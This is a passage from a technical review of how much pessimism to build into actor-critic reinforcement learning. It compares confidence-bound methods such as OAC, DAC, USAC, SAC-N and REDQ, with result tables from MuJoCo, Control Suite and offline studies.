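The preference for A is useful if B lies outside a fixed dataset, because B's mean of 12 is then extrapolated and no new data will test it. There are usually many such actions, and an actor that follows the mean tends to choose the most overrated one. Suppose 20 unfamiliar actions are each worth 8, and their mean estimates have independent errors as large as the disagreement of 3. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 13.6, so an actor that follows the mean prefers that action to A and loses 2 points of value. To prefer A, the actor needs a $\beta$ above 1.8, well above the switching point for a single unfamiliar action. This helps explain why Ghasemipour and colleagues'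 offline algorithm MSG worked well with weights of 4 and 8 in the actor's objective.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply this preference as an extra step. Their method shifts the actor's chosen action a short distance along the gradient of the LCB, with $\beta=1$. It uses the shifted action in both the target and the actor's training, and shrinks the allowed distance to zero over the course of training. They say the method helps because the shift leads to actions with lower disagreement, whose values contain smaller errors. The shift does tend to lower disagreement, but where the mean and the disagreement rise together and the mean rises faster, the LCB with $\beta=1$ also rises, and the shift leads towards more disagreement.

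### Optimistic Actor-Critic

The online trap has a name, pessimistic underexploration, which comes from Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*. Their account concerns the spread of the actor's actions as well as their average. An actor such as SAC's outputs a normal distribution over actions and samples from it. Suppose the lower bound has a false maximum:

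1. The actor starts with a broad distribution and moves towards the maximum, because the lower bound rises in that direction.
2. When it gets there, it narrows its distribution, because actions on either side have lower estimates.
3. The agent now rarely samples actions far from the false maximum, and those are the actions that would show the critics their mistake.

SAC's reward for random behaviour keeps the distribution from collapsing completely. Ciosek and colleagues argue that this helps somewhat, but that the agent needs to explore more around a false maximum than elsewhere. They report evidence of the problem on the Ant robot.

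They point out a second inefficiency, unrelated to pessimism. A normal distribution samples equally on both sides of its centre. The actor changes slowly, so its past versions have usually explored the side it came from, and half the new samples repeat that exploration.

Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) addresses both problems with a separate exploration policy. Let the actor's distribution have centre $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For each new state, OAC computes the gradient $g$ of $\mu(a)-\beta s(a)$ at $m$ with a negative $\beta$, which makes it an upper confidence bound. It then samples from a distribution with the same covariance and a shifted centre:

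$$m_E = m + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}}.$$

This shift maximises a linear approximation of the upper bound while limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, to at most $\delta$. The limit keeps the agent close to familiar behaviour, where the approximation holds. With a one-dimensional action, the formula moves the centre by $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations towards higher upper bounds, however steep the gradient is.

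OAC uses the upper confidence bound only to collect data. It trains the critics on the minimum of two estimates and the actor on a lower confidence bound, so optimistic estimates can't enter the targets and accumulate.

Ciosek and colleagues don't discuss a weakness of their formula. The shift is proportional to the actor's spread, so if the actor has narrowed around a false maximum, the exploration policy also stays close to it. They say in their introduction that the upper bound sets the covariance of exploration, but in their derivation the covariance doesn't change. OAC therefore still depends on SAC's reward for randomness to keep the distribution wide.

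OAC's gains over SAC were modest. On Humanoid, with four updates per step, OAC finished with an average return of 5,033 and SAC with 4,586, and their 90% confidence intervals didn't overlap. In that comparison, the two methods used slightly different update rates for their target networks. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and about the same on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah results varied too much to draw a conclusion.

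One ablation by Ciosek and colleagues isolates the effect of optimism by keeping the shifted exploration policy but computing the shift from the lower bound. Performance dropped on Humanoid but changed little or not at all on the other tasks. Some of OAC's advantage on those tasks may therefore come from shifting the policy's centre, rather than from optimism. In later runs by another group, described below, OAC performed worse than SAC on four of five robots.

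### Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic

Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, replace OAC's local shift with a second actor network. Their algorithm, DAC, trains two critics and two actors. The cautious actor maximises a lower bound, supplies the next actions in the targets, and acts during evaluation. The optimistic actor maximises an upper bound and only collects data. Because it is a full network, it can find a maximum of the upper bound that a linear approximation would miss, and it can spread its actions more widely than the cautious actor.

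The cautious actor learns from data that the other actor collects, so the two must not diverge too far. DAC adds a penalty on their divergence and sets a target for it. When the divergence is above the target, the algorithm reduces the optimism and strengthens the penalty, and it does the reverse when the divergence is below the target.

Nauman and Cygan compared DAC with SAC, TD3, OAC and two methods with adjustable pessimism on 30 simulated control tasks, using ten seeds per task and the same network designs for all methods. DAC reached the best competitor's final performance in 60% as many steps, and took about 15% more computing time than SAC. They also tested versions of DAC with parts removed on 15 of the tasks. The table gives the performance of these versions relative to full DAC after 500,000 steps.

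| Version | 2 updates per step | 16 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full DAC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimistic actor alone | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Two actors, no penalty on divergence | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Two actors, no randomness in the optimistic one | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Two actors, fixed optimism | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The optimistic actor fails almost completely when it both explores and supplies the actions for the targets. This is strong evidence that an actor with both roles can't safely follow an upper bound. It fits the theory, since such an actor favors actions whose values the critics overestimate most, and the targets pass those errors back to earlier states. The ablation is weaker evidence on whether optimism improves the data. Testing that would require a version with two actors in which the exploring one is neutral, which the table doesn't include.

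Nauman and Cygan also justify caution in a different way, by showing that a cautious actor behaves roughly like a risk-averse person maximising an exponential utility. On this view, preferring A to B is a rational choice rather than a correction for overestimation. The match is only approximate, because an exponential utility penalises the variance $s^2$, which would make B's penalty nine times as large as A's, whereas an LCB penalises the standard deviation $s$ and makes it three times as large. The argument also treats the critics' errors as fixed, like the odds in a lottery, but an online agent can reduce its errors about B by trying B.

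### How the designs compare

Two more methods are meant to make exploration bolder without a second actor. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains one network to represent a family of policies, each with a different $\beta$ in its targets. The actor always maximizes the mean value estimate, and the agent explores with the less pessimistic policies. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of Cetin and Celiktutan's paper, proposes pessimism annealing. It subtracts an amount from the actor's $\beta$ and shrinks that amount during training, so the actor's objective is least pessimistic at the start.

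*Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more general framework, Utility Soft Actor-Critic (USAC), which lets the user set separate pessimism weights for the target and the actor. The table shows where each method applies pessimism.

| Method | Target | Actor's objective | Who collects the data |
|---|---|---|---|
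| TD3 | minimum of two | first critic | the actor, plus noise |
| SAC | minimum of two | minimum of two | the actor |
| SAC-N | minimum of $N$ | minimum of $N$ | usually a fixed dataset |
| REDQ | minimum of a random pair | mean of all | the actor |
| Realistic Actor-Critic | LCB with varying $\beta$ | mean of all | the actor, with a low $\beta$ |
| MSG | each critic's own estimate | LCB, $\beta$ of 4 or 8 | a fixed dataset |
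| OAC | minimum of two | LCB | a shifted copy of the actor |
| DAC | LCB | LCB | a second, optimistic actor |
| USAC | LCB, first weight | LCB, second weight | the actor |

TD3 uses the minimum of its critics' estimates only in its targets, as Werge and colleagues point out, although Tasdighi and colleagues write that its actor follows the minimum. The actor is therefore pessimistic only because the critics learn from pessimistic targets.

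### Tests that change only the actor

USAC makes it possible to hold the target fixed and vary the actor. Its starting point is the exponential utility, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Q}]$, where the average is over the critics' possible estimates. When those estimates follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, and $\lambda$ scales inversely with their spread, the utility becomes an LCB with

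$$\beta = \frac{\ln(1-\kappa^2)}{\sqrt2\,\kappa}.$$

The user chooses $\kappa$ between −1 and 1, and negative values are cautious. A $\kappa$ of −0.83 gives $\beta=1$, the minimum of two critics.

Tasdighi and colleagues tried three settings for the target and five for the actor on five MuJoCo robots. The next table lists their best settings as values of $\beta$ and compares the returns with those of the default, which uses $\beta=1$ for both the target and the actor. The returns are averages over five seeds after a million steps, with standard deviations.

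| Robot | Best $\beta$ in target | Best $\beta$ in actor | Return, best setting | Return, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 2.80 | 5,158 ± 1,186 | 5,139 ± 978 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | −0.41 | 3,442 ± 247 | 3,194 ± 810 |
| Walker2d | 1.00 | 0 | 4,530 ± 767 | 4,525 ± 534 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 0.41 | 11,736 ± 317 | 11,024 ± 849 |
| Humanoid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5,602 ± 505 | 5,602 ± 505 |

They conclude that the targets should be pessimistic, while the right setting for the actor depends on the task. The best actor weights range from very cautious on Ant to mildly optimistic on Hopper. But on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where the best setting differs from the default only in the actor's weight, the gains are 19, 248 and 5 points. The gains on Ant and Walker2d are tiny compared with the spread between seeds. The gain on Hopper is about one standard deviation of the best setting's returns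 and less than a third of the default's standard deviation.

Another comparison in the same paper shows how large chance differences can be. USAC's default uses the same summaries as SAC, yet it scored 383 points more than SAC on Ant and 768 more on Walker2d. These gaps between two nearly identical algorithms are far larger than the gaps between the best and default actors on those robots, so the returns are only weak evidence that each robot needs its own weight for the actor. OAC trailed SAC on every robot except Hopper, but this is also hard to interpret because the standard deviations were often above 1,000.

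The choice of actor objective should matter more with more critics. With two critics and $\beta$ between −1 and 1, the objective lies between the lower estimate and the higher one. Taking the minimum of ten is a much stronger penalty than taking the minimum of two. Bai and colleagues tested the choice offline with PBRL, their own algorithm, which trains ten critics. They kept the critics' training the same and used the minimum, mean or maximum of the ten estimates as the actor's objective. With independent normal errors, these correspond on average to a $\beta$ of about 1.67, 0 and −1.67.

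Of the three actor objectives Bai and colleagues compared, the minimum of the ensemble's value estimates did best. The mean gave reasonable results but could be unstable on the "medium-replay" data, which mix the behaviour of many versions of a controller. The maximum did worse on both datasets tested, which they attribute to overestimation. They report learning curves but no table of scores. Theory predicts this order in offline learning, but two datasets are too few to show how much worse the mean usually performs than the minimum.

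### Whether cautious targets make a cautious actor redundant

Critics trained on penalised targets already give low estimates to uncertain actions, so subtracting disagreement again in the actor's objective might count the same uncertainty twice. Bai and colleagues say the actor in their own method doesn't need a large penalty because the critics are already pessimistic.

When critics share a target, an actor that follows the LCB with the same $\beta$ as the target penalizes each step's disagreement only once. The critics' mean estimate already includes the penalties for later steps, $\gamma\beta s_1+\gamma^2\beta s_2+\dots$, where $s_t$ is the disagreement $t$ steps ahead. It doesn't include a penalty for disagreement about the current action, $s_0$, so the LCB adds one by subtracting $\beta s_0$. An actor that follows the mean therefore accounts for disagreement at later steps but not about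 the action it is choosing. In practice the separation is less clean, because a network that learns lower values for some actions will often lower its estimates for similar ones.

The objection is stronger with independent targets, because disagreement among the estimators then already includes uncertainty about later steps. A penalty in the targets therefore overlaps with one in the actor's objective. MSG avoids this overlap by leaving its targets unpenalised.

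PBRL doesn't avoid double counting. Each of its critics learns from its own next estimate minus 0.01 times the disagreement. With $\gamma=0.99$ and constant disagreement $s$, these small penalties accumulate to $0.99s$. PBRL also samples actions from the current policy and trains the critics to lower their estimates for them in proportion to disagreement, so this second penalty applies directly to the actions the actor is considering. Taking the minimum of ten critics then subtracts about another $1.67s$. If double counting did serious harm offline, it should have shown up here, but the minimum beat the mean.

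According to Bai and colleagues, the minimum protects the actor from isolated large values, which can arise when a neural network fits its targets imperfectly. Penalised targets don't remove these values, because training corrects a critic only at the states and actions it samples, and the estimate can still spike between them. The actor searches for high values, so it will find the spikes. In the example of ten critics with one false peak, an actor that followed the mean climbed the peak, while one that followed the minimum didn't. The result would be the same if penalised targets had lowered all ten estimates by 50.

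The minimum gives no such protection against isolated low values, so a single critic's mistake can make the actor avoid a good action. Li and colleagues criticise the minimum for this and say it causes underexploration.

The harm from a lower confidence bound in the actor's objective depends on whether the agent learns from a fixed dataset or online. With a fixed dataset, avoiding a good action loses some value, but pursuing an action that the critics overestimate can ruin the policy. An online agent can try the overestimated action and correct the critics, so the actor needs less protection. Consistent with this, when Werge and colleagues let an online agent learn the weights for both the target and the actor, the target's weight settled at a cautious value, while the actor's stayed between neutral and optimistic.

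## Evidence from agents that collect their own data

The broadest evidence on how much caution an online agent needs comes from Werge and colleagues. They tested SAC and REDQ on five MuJoCo robots and nine DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with ten seeds per agent on each task, in two settings. In one setting, each agent trained ten critics, made 20 updates per step and collected 300,000 steps. In the other, it trained two critics, made one update per step and collected a million steps. The network design, learning rate and discount factor were the same in both.

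### Ten critics and two critics on 14 tasks

The table gives interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results so that a few unusual runs don't dominate. The first five tasks use MuJoCo's own reward scales, and returns on the rest can range from 0 to 1,000.

| Task | REDQ, 10 critics | SAC-N, 10 critics | REDQ, 2 critics | SAC, 2 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,828 | 1 | 4,595 | 5,164 |
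| HalfCheetah | 8,678 | 5,425 | 11,400 | 11,074 |
| Hopper | 3,415 | 2,063 | 2,254 | 3,458 |
| Humanoid | 5,404 | 5,341 | 5,271 | 5,281 |
| Walker2d | 4,749 | 1,035 | 4,378 | 4,396 |
| Cheetah-run | 866 | 635 | 844 | 779 |
| Hopper-hop | 54 | 0 | 242 | 80 |
| Hopper-stand | 109 | 0 | 940 | 896 |
| Humanoid-run | 131 | 1 | 178 | 159 |
| Humanoid-stand | 559 | 9 | 749 | 616 |
| Humanoid-walk | 454 | 2 | 558 | 563 |
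| Quadruped-run | 847 | 43 | 891 | 865 |
| Quadruped-walk | 932 | 112 | 945 | 941 |
| Walker-run | 649 | 258 | 781 | 740 |

With ten critics, SAC-N earned a lower return than REDQ on every task, and less than 6% of REDQ's return on seven of them. With two critics, the algorithms were close on most tasks, and SAC was ahead on five. In the earlier example with two equally good actions, SAC-N similarly underestimates value much more than REDQ does with ten critics, while both underestimate it only slightly with two.

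SAC-N scored low on Quadruped-run and Ant, but not every run failed on Quadruped-run. The plain mean there was 209 (standard deviation 338), far above the interquartile mean of 43, so a few runs must have done much better than the rest. On Ant, the plain mean and the interquartile mean were both 1, and the standard deviation was 4, so no run learned anything useful.

Humanoid is the exception. SAC-N nearly matched REDQ there, and its plain mean was slightly higher, at 4,903 against 4,718. But it learned more slowly, with an area under the learning curve of 2,357 against 3,031.

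The reward may explain part of the difference between Humanoid and Ant. MuJoCo's standard settings give Humanoid 5 points for each step it stays upright and Ant only 1, so it takes a much larger penalty to make staying up look worse than falling on Humanoid. A humanoid that stays upright for all 1,000 steps of an episode gets 5,000 points from this bonus alone, so scores around 5,400 are weak evidence of how well it walks. An Ant that simply stood still would get about 1,000 points, yet SAC-N scored 1. An agent would score roughly that by ending each episode almost at once, which is the behavior the fixed-point calculation predicts when the penalty exceeds the reward. Episode lengths would help confirm this explanation. It can't be the full explanation, because Hopper and Walker2d also give 1 point per step and SAC-N did better on both.

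### What the comparison isolates

Ensemble size, update-to-data ratio and the amount of experience all differ between the two settings. The ten-critic agents made about 6 million critic updates on 300,000 steps of data, while the two-critic agents made about 1 million updates on a million steps. SAC-N's collapse therefore can't be attributed to the number of critics alone.

The setting also made a large difference for DSAC, another method in the comparison. DSAC is a relative of SAC whose critics learn the whole distribution of returns. It scored 4,773 on Ant and 632 on Humanoid-walk with one update per step, but 776 and 2 with 20 updates per step and less experience. It used two critics in both settings, so a large ensemble can't have caused the low scores.

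On Humanoid, DSAC fell from 6,468 to 908, while SAC-N reached 5,341 with the same update ratio and budget. Chen and colleagues had also found that two-critic SAC did poorly on Humanoid at an update ratio of 20. The extra critics, or the caution that came with them, may have protected SAC-N here, so SAC-N can be much too cautious for one task and well suited to another.

SAC-N and REDQ also differ in the target and the actor's objective, and it isn't clear from the scores which difference matters more. Chen and colleagues' ablation on Ant suggests that the target is enough to cause the failure, because their variant kept REDQ's actor objective and still failed when the target used the minimum over more than three critics.

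The comparison is cleaner with two critics, because REDQ's random pair is then always the same pair and its target should be identical to SAC's. Only the actor's objective differs. REDQ uses the mean of the two critics, while SAC uses the minimum, which is more cautious. REDQ did better on eight of the nine Control Suite tasks, and SAC did better on four of the five MuJoCo robots. Most of these margins are small, but SAC did much better on MuJoCo's Hopper and much worse on the Control Suite's Hopper-hop.

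### A minimum over six critics at one update per step

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the number of critics in the minimum from that of the update ratio. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) train agents that must earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. In some of their tasks, the agent incurs the cost by moving too fast. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, normally has three pairs of reward critics. It takes the lower estimate in each pair, averages the three values, and uses this average in both the target and the actor's objective.

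They compared this with taking the minimum over all the critics in both places. On a two-legged walker with a speed limit, the averaging version learned, while the minimum version stayed near its starting performance throughout training. SL-SAC updates its critics once per step, so a minimum over several critics can fail even without a high update ratio. With independent normal errors, the expected penalty is 0.56σ for the average of the pairs' minimums and 1.27σ for the minimum of all six critics.

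The experiment covers only one task, and SL-SAC, unlike ordinary SAC, adds random noise to its critics' updates to keep them from converging on the same estimates. This noise may make the estimates differ more, which would increase the penalty from taking the minimum, so ordinary SAC critics might have performed better.

Keswani and colleagues also varied the ensemble size while keeping the averaging rule. Three pairs of critics did better than one, and five or ten pairs performed about the same as three. Even 20 critics did not hurt performance when pessimism was applied only within each pair. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for REDQ with a fixed subset size.

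### Small actors

Taking the minimum of only two critics can also be too cautious. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) studied SAC agents with an actor much smaller than the critics, a design that is attractive for robots because only the actor has to run after training. They reduced the actor's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 128, 32 or 8. The smallest actor had about 1% of the original number of weights. Returns on the Control Suite fell as the actor shrank.

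A small actor may perform poorly because its network cannot represent a good policy, because it collects poor data, or both. To separate these causes, Mastikhina and colleagues trained a full-sized actor on experience that smaller actors had collected. The full-sized actor did worse when the data came from a smaller actor. They also trained the smallest actor on a full-sized actor's experience for part or all of its training. This generally improved its returns on the tasks where shrinking the actor had hurt most, although using that experience throughout training sometimes lowered them. Poor data therefore explain at least part of small actors' poorer performance.

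They then replaced the minimum of the two critics with the mean or the maximum, in both the target and the actor's objective, which changes the pessimism weight $\beta$ from 1 to 0 or −1. Small actors often improved substantially, and on Hopper-hop some of them beat a full-sized actor trained with the minimum. The change also helped the smallest actor in DrQ, a version of SAC that learns from images, but the effect was weaker.

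Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the original problem to underestimation, because agents with small actors gave lower value estimates on a common set of data. Lower estimates aren't conclusive evidence of this, since a worse policy also has lower true values, and they compared the estimates with the full-sized agent's rather than with the returns each policy collected. The result of replacing the minimum is stronger evidence, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. But it doesn't show whether the target or the actor was too cautious, as both changed together.

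The success of the maximum is surprising because a single optimistic actor failed almost completely in Nauman and Cygan's ablation. One possible reason is that a policy with eight units per layer is too small to fit its actions to every false peak in the critics' value estimates, so it may need less protection from them. Neither group tested this explanation.

### A larger ensemble without deliberate caution

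Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, enlarged an ensemble without making it more pessimistic. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, trains five copies of BBF, a large-network agent for Atari games, and averages their estimates when it chooses an action and when it computes a target. Each copy samples different batches from its own replay buffer, which makes the copies' errors more independent.

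They tested it on Atari 100K, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent has only 100,000 steps to learn each game, or about two hours of play. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to an average human. With five seeds per game and a ratio of two updates per step, the interquartile means were:

| Agent | Approximate number of weights | Score | Computing time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
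| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| One enlarged BBF network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 |
| MeanQ-BBF, five networks | 195 million | 0.96 | 8 |

The enlarged single network did worse than the original, so the ensemble's gain didn't come simply from having more weights. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games, a modest improvement that took eight times the computing time. Computing time rises faster than the number of copies because each copy's target requires estimates from all five.

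Feigenbaum and colleagues switched off BBF's Double DQN component because they reasoned that averaging the ensemble's estimates already reduces overestimation, so a further correction would do more harm than good. For two equally good actions with independent normal errors, averaging five estimates does reduce the expected overestimation, from 0.56σ to 0.25σ. Their results show that a larger ensemble can help without a further correction. But they didn't run the ensemble with Double DQN or with a minimum over its members, so they didn't test whether either would have hurt.

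### Regularised networks in place of the minimum

Better network design can also reduce the need for caution. Much of this work builds on a 2024 study by Nauman and co-authors on regularisation, techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, summarises the study as finding that regularisation reduces overestimation by reducing overfitting. Mastikhina and colleagues cite it for the benefits of layer normalisation but note that some overestimation remains. If the network keeps the critics' errors small, there is less overestimation to correct, and taking the minimum of two critics may lower value estimates unnecessarily. This fits with *FastTD3*, which generally favours the minimum for critics without layer normalisation.

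Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations*, tested the minimum in a more heavily regularised agent called CIR. It is a version of SAC with large critics and layer normalisation, and its first layer squashes every signal to between −1 and 1. They expected this design to make the value estimates conservative already, so they replaced the minimum in the target with a mixture:

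$$\lambda\min(Q_1,Q_2) + (1-\lambda)\max(Q_1,Q_2).$$

With two critics, the minimum is $\mu-s$ and the maximum is $\mu+s$, so the mixture equals $\mu-\beta s$ with $\beta=2\lambda-1$. The default $\lambda=0.3$ gives $\beta=-0.4$, which makes the target mildly optimistic. The actor follows the mean of the two critics.

Lyu and colleagues compared this mixture with the minimum on 14 Control Suite tasks and with the mean on a partly different set. The table lists ten tasks, with a dash where they didn't test the mean.

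| Task | Minimum, $\beta=1$ | Mean, $\beta=0$ | Mixture, $\beta=-0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot-swingup | 9 | 476 | 444 |
| Hopper-hop | 35 | 110 | 280 |
| Hopper-stand | 448 | 653 | 822 |
| Humanoid-run | 1 | 167 | 174 |
| Humanoid-stand | 584 | 806 | 846 |
| Humanoid-walk | 550 | 418 | 529 |
| Walker-run | 793 | 818 | 810 |
| Dog-run | 387 | – | 327 |
| Dog-trot | 688 | – | 685 |
| Dog-walk | 910 | – | 881 |

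Across all 14 tasks, the average return was 568 with the minimum and 675 with the mixture. Almost all of this difference comes from the first five tasks in the table, where the minimum gave much lower returns. It gave slightly higher returns on five others, including three of the four tasks with a simulated dog.

On the ten tasks with results for all three versions, the averages were 505 for the minimum, 608 for the mean and 663 for the mixture. Replacing the minimum with the mean, which removes the pessimism, accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The evidence that the mixture's optimism helps further is weaker, because returns varied widely between runs. On Hopper-stand, for example, the standard deviation was 175 for the mean and 211 for the mixture.

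Removing layer normalisation from CIR while keeping the optimistic target reduced its return from 327 to 18 on Dog-run and from 685 to 220 on Dog-trot, but raised it slightly on Dog-stand. This suggests that a less cautious target depends on regularisation in some tasks. Testing a version with neither layer normalisation nor optimism would show whether using the minimum could recover the lost return.

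The minimum remains useful on some tasks even with regularisation. For HumanoidBench, a harder set of tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, Lyu and colleagues set $\lambda=1$, which restores the full minimum. They therefore used the same network design with two quite different levels of pessimism, depending on the benchmark.

### How the best level of caution varies by task

Özalp varied the level of caution more finely with STAC, an algorithm that uses a single critic instead of an ensemble. The critic outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each state and action. The standard deviation reflects how much the target varies from one step to the next because of chance events in the environment and changes in the policy. STAC subtracts $\beta$ times this standard deviation from the mean in both the target and the actor's objective. Values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable with weights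 on an ensemble's disagreement, but the experiment still shows how different tasks respond to more caution.

All networks had layer normalisation and light dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of units during training. The table shows interquartile means over the last 1% of evaluation episodes, with five seeds per setting.

| Task | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.125$ | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=0.375$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
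|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| BipedalWalker | 172 | 125 | 263 | 308 | 305 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 62 | 119 | 43 | 0 | −60 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |
| Swimmer | 104 | 94 | 70 | 54 | 46 |
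| Walker2d | 4,299 | 6,306 | 5,842 | 5,795 | 5,539 |

Using no caution worked best on three tasks, a little caution on four, and a larger amount on two. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 nearly tripled the return on Hopper but cut it by more than half on Swimmer.

Özalp also compared the critic's estimates with the policy's actual returns. Low weights left the critic overestimating in tasks such as Hopper and Humanoid, while high weights made it underestimate in tasks such as HalfCheetah and LunarLander. Returns were worse in both cases. This is more direct evidence than scores alone because it links the worse returns to the direction of the value error.

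The two BipedalWalker tasks use the same robot, but the best weight was 0.375 on the easier terrain and 0.125 on the harder one. Özalp suggests that most of the uncertainty in the easier task comes from the critic's errors, which caution corrects, and that more of it comes from the environment in the harder task, where too much caution discourages exploration.

Across studies, agents do best on HalfCheetah with little caution. Fujimoto and colleagues found that removing TD3's minimum slightly raised the return on HalfCheetah, and Tasdighi and colleagues' best target weight for it was 0.25, compared with 1 for the other four robots. This pattern is unlikely to be chance, since it appears with three different algorithms. It may be partly because HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so a bad action loses less reward.

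Özalp also argues that caution based on the spread of the target works better than the minimum of two critics. STAC beat a version that took the minimum of two such critics on eight of nine tasks. However, STAC had the advantage of using the best weight and dropout settings found for each task. With a weight of 0.125 and the same dropout on every task, it would have been ahead on only five.

### Agents trained against an adversary

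*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where both too little and too much caution could be harmful. It trains an agent against an adversary, a second agent that disturbs the robot and earns reward when the first one fails. The aim is to learn policies that still work when conditions such as friction or mass change. Because the adversary keeps learning, the value of each action keeps changing, and a single critic's estimates can become unstable.

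UACER gives each of the two agents an ensemble of critics, which Wu and colleagues found made the value estimates more robust than a single critic did. They warn that simple pessimistic estimates can hinder learning when values fluctuate heavily. The critics may then disagree because their targets are moving rather than because an action is risky or unfamiliar, so a penalty on disagreement would discourage useful actions too. UACER therefore uses more optimistic estimates early in training, to encourage exploration, and more conservative ones later.

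### Conditions that separate the results

The clearest contrast is between the one-legged hoppers in MuJoCo and the Control Suite, where caution had opposite effects. The table compares the more cautious version of each algorithm with the less cautious one.

| Task | Comparison | More cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo Hopper | Fujimoto and colleagues, target with or without the minimum | 3,305 | 1,837 |
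| MuJoCo Hopper | Werge and colleagues, actor follows the minimum or the mean | 3,458 | 2,254 |
| MuJoCo Hopper | Özalp, $\beta$ of 0.5 or 0 | 3,364 | 1,132 |
| Hopper-hop | Werge and colleagues, actor follows the minimum or the mean | 80 | 242 |
| Hopper-hop | Lyu and colleagues, target uses the minimum or the mixture | 35 | 280 |
| Hopper-stand | Werge and colleagues, actor follows the minimum or the mean | 896 | 940 |
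| Hopper-stand | Lyu and colleagues, target uses the minimum or the mixture | 448 | 822 |

A likely reason is that the two benchmarks reward the robot differently. MuJoCo's Hopper starts upright and gets a point for every step it stays up, and its episode ends when it falls. Overestimating the value of one action can therefore lose it all its later rewards, while even an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions gets some reward from the start. The Control Suite's hopper gets no reward until it lifts its body off the ground, and its episodes always run to full length. It loses little by falling, but an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions may never find the reward. Acrobot-swingup and Humanoid-run, where the minimum almost completely failed in Lyu and colleagues' tests, also give very little reward until the agent gets upright.

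This explanation is inferred from separate studies, none of which changed the reward or the rule for ending episodes while keeping the robot and algorithm the same. Some results also fit it poorly. On Humanoid-walk, where a robot on the ground likewise gets almost no reward, the minimum did as well as the mixture. On MuJoCo's Hopper, Tasdighi and colleagues' best actor was mildly optimistic, although its advantage was small compared with the differences between runs.

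The evidence that the number of critics in the minimum matters is more direct. Chen and colleagues varied this number on Ant while keeping the rest of REDQ the same, and Keswani and colleagues compared the minimum of their whole ensemble with an average of pairs on one walker. In both cases, the minimum over more critics failed. These tests cover only two robots, and SAC-N's success on Humanoid shows that the failure isn't universal.

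There is also direct evidence for the role of the actor's size, because Mastikhina and colleagues changed the actor separately from the way they summarised the critics. The evidence on regularisation is less complete. *FastTD3* links the choice between minimum and mean to layer normalisation, but CIR never tests the minimum with an unnormalised network.

The effect of the update ratio on a minimum over many critics remains an inference. The fixed-point calculation implies that more updates per step let pessimism build up before new data can correct it, and SAC-N's worst failures occurred at a ratio of 20. But DSAC's failures at the same ratio show that frequent updates can cause trouble even with two critics. Running SAC-N with two, five and ten critics at ratios of both 1 and 20, with the same number of environment steps, would separate the effect of the update ratio from that of the number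 of critics. Recording the errors in the value estimates would also show whether the estimates in each failed run were too low or too high.

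## Evidence from fixed datasets and from fine-tuning afterwards

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test an action that it overvalues, so nothing corrects the error. Underestimates also go uncorrected, but the agent only misses the reward that the neglected action would have brought. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to data that cover only some situations and actions, and to the difference between the policy that the agent should learn and the one that collected the data.

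### Why pessimism can get by with less data

A single choice is enough to show the theoretical case. For each action $a$, the data give an estimate $\hat q(a)$ and a width $b(a)$, such that the true value $q(a)$ almost certainly lies within $b(a)$ of the estimate. The width shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the action appears $n$ times. A pessimistic agent picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat q(a)-b(a)$. If $a^*$ is the best action, then

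$$q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat q(\hat a)-b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat q(a^*)-b(a^*) \;\ge\; q(a^*)-2b(a^*).$$

The first and last steps hold because the widths are valid, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred $\hat a$. The agent therefore loses at most $2b(a^*)$, however poorly the data cover the other actions. An agent that picks the action with the highest $\hat q$ can lose up to $b(a^*)+b(\hat a)$, so it needs good data on every action it might choose.

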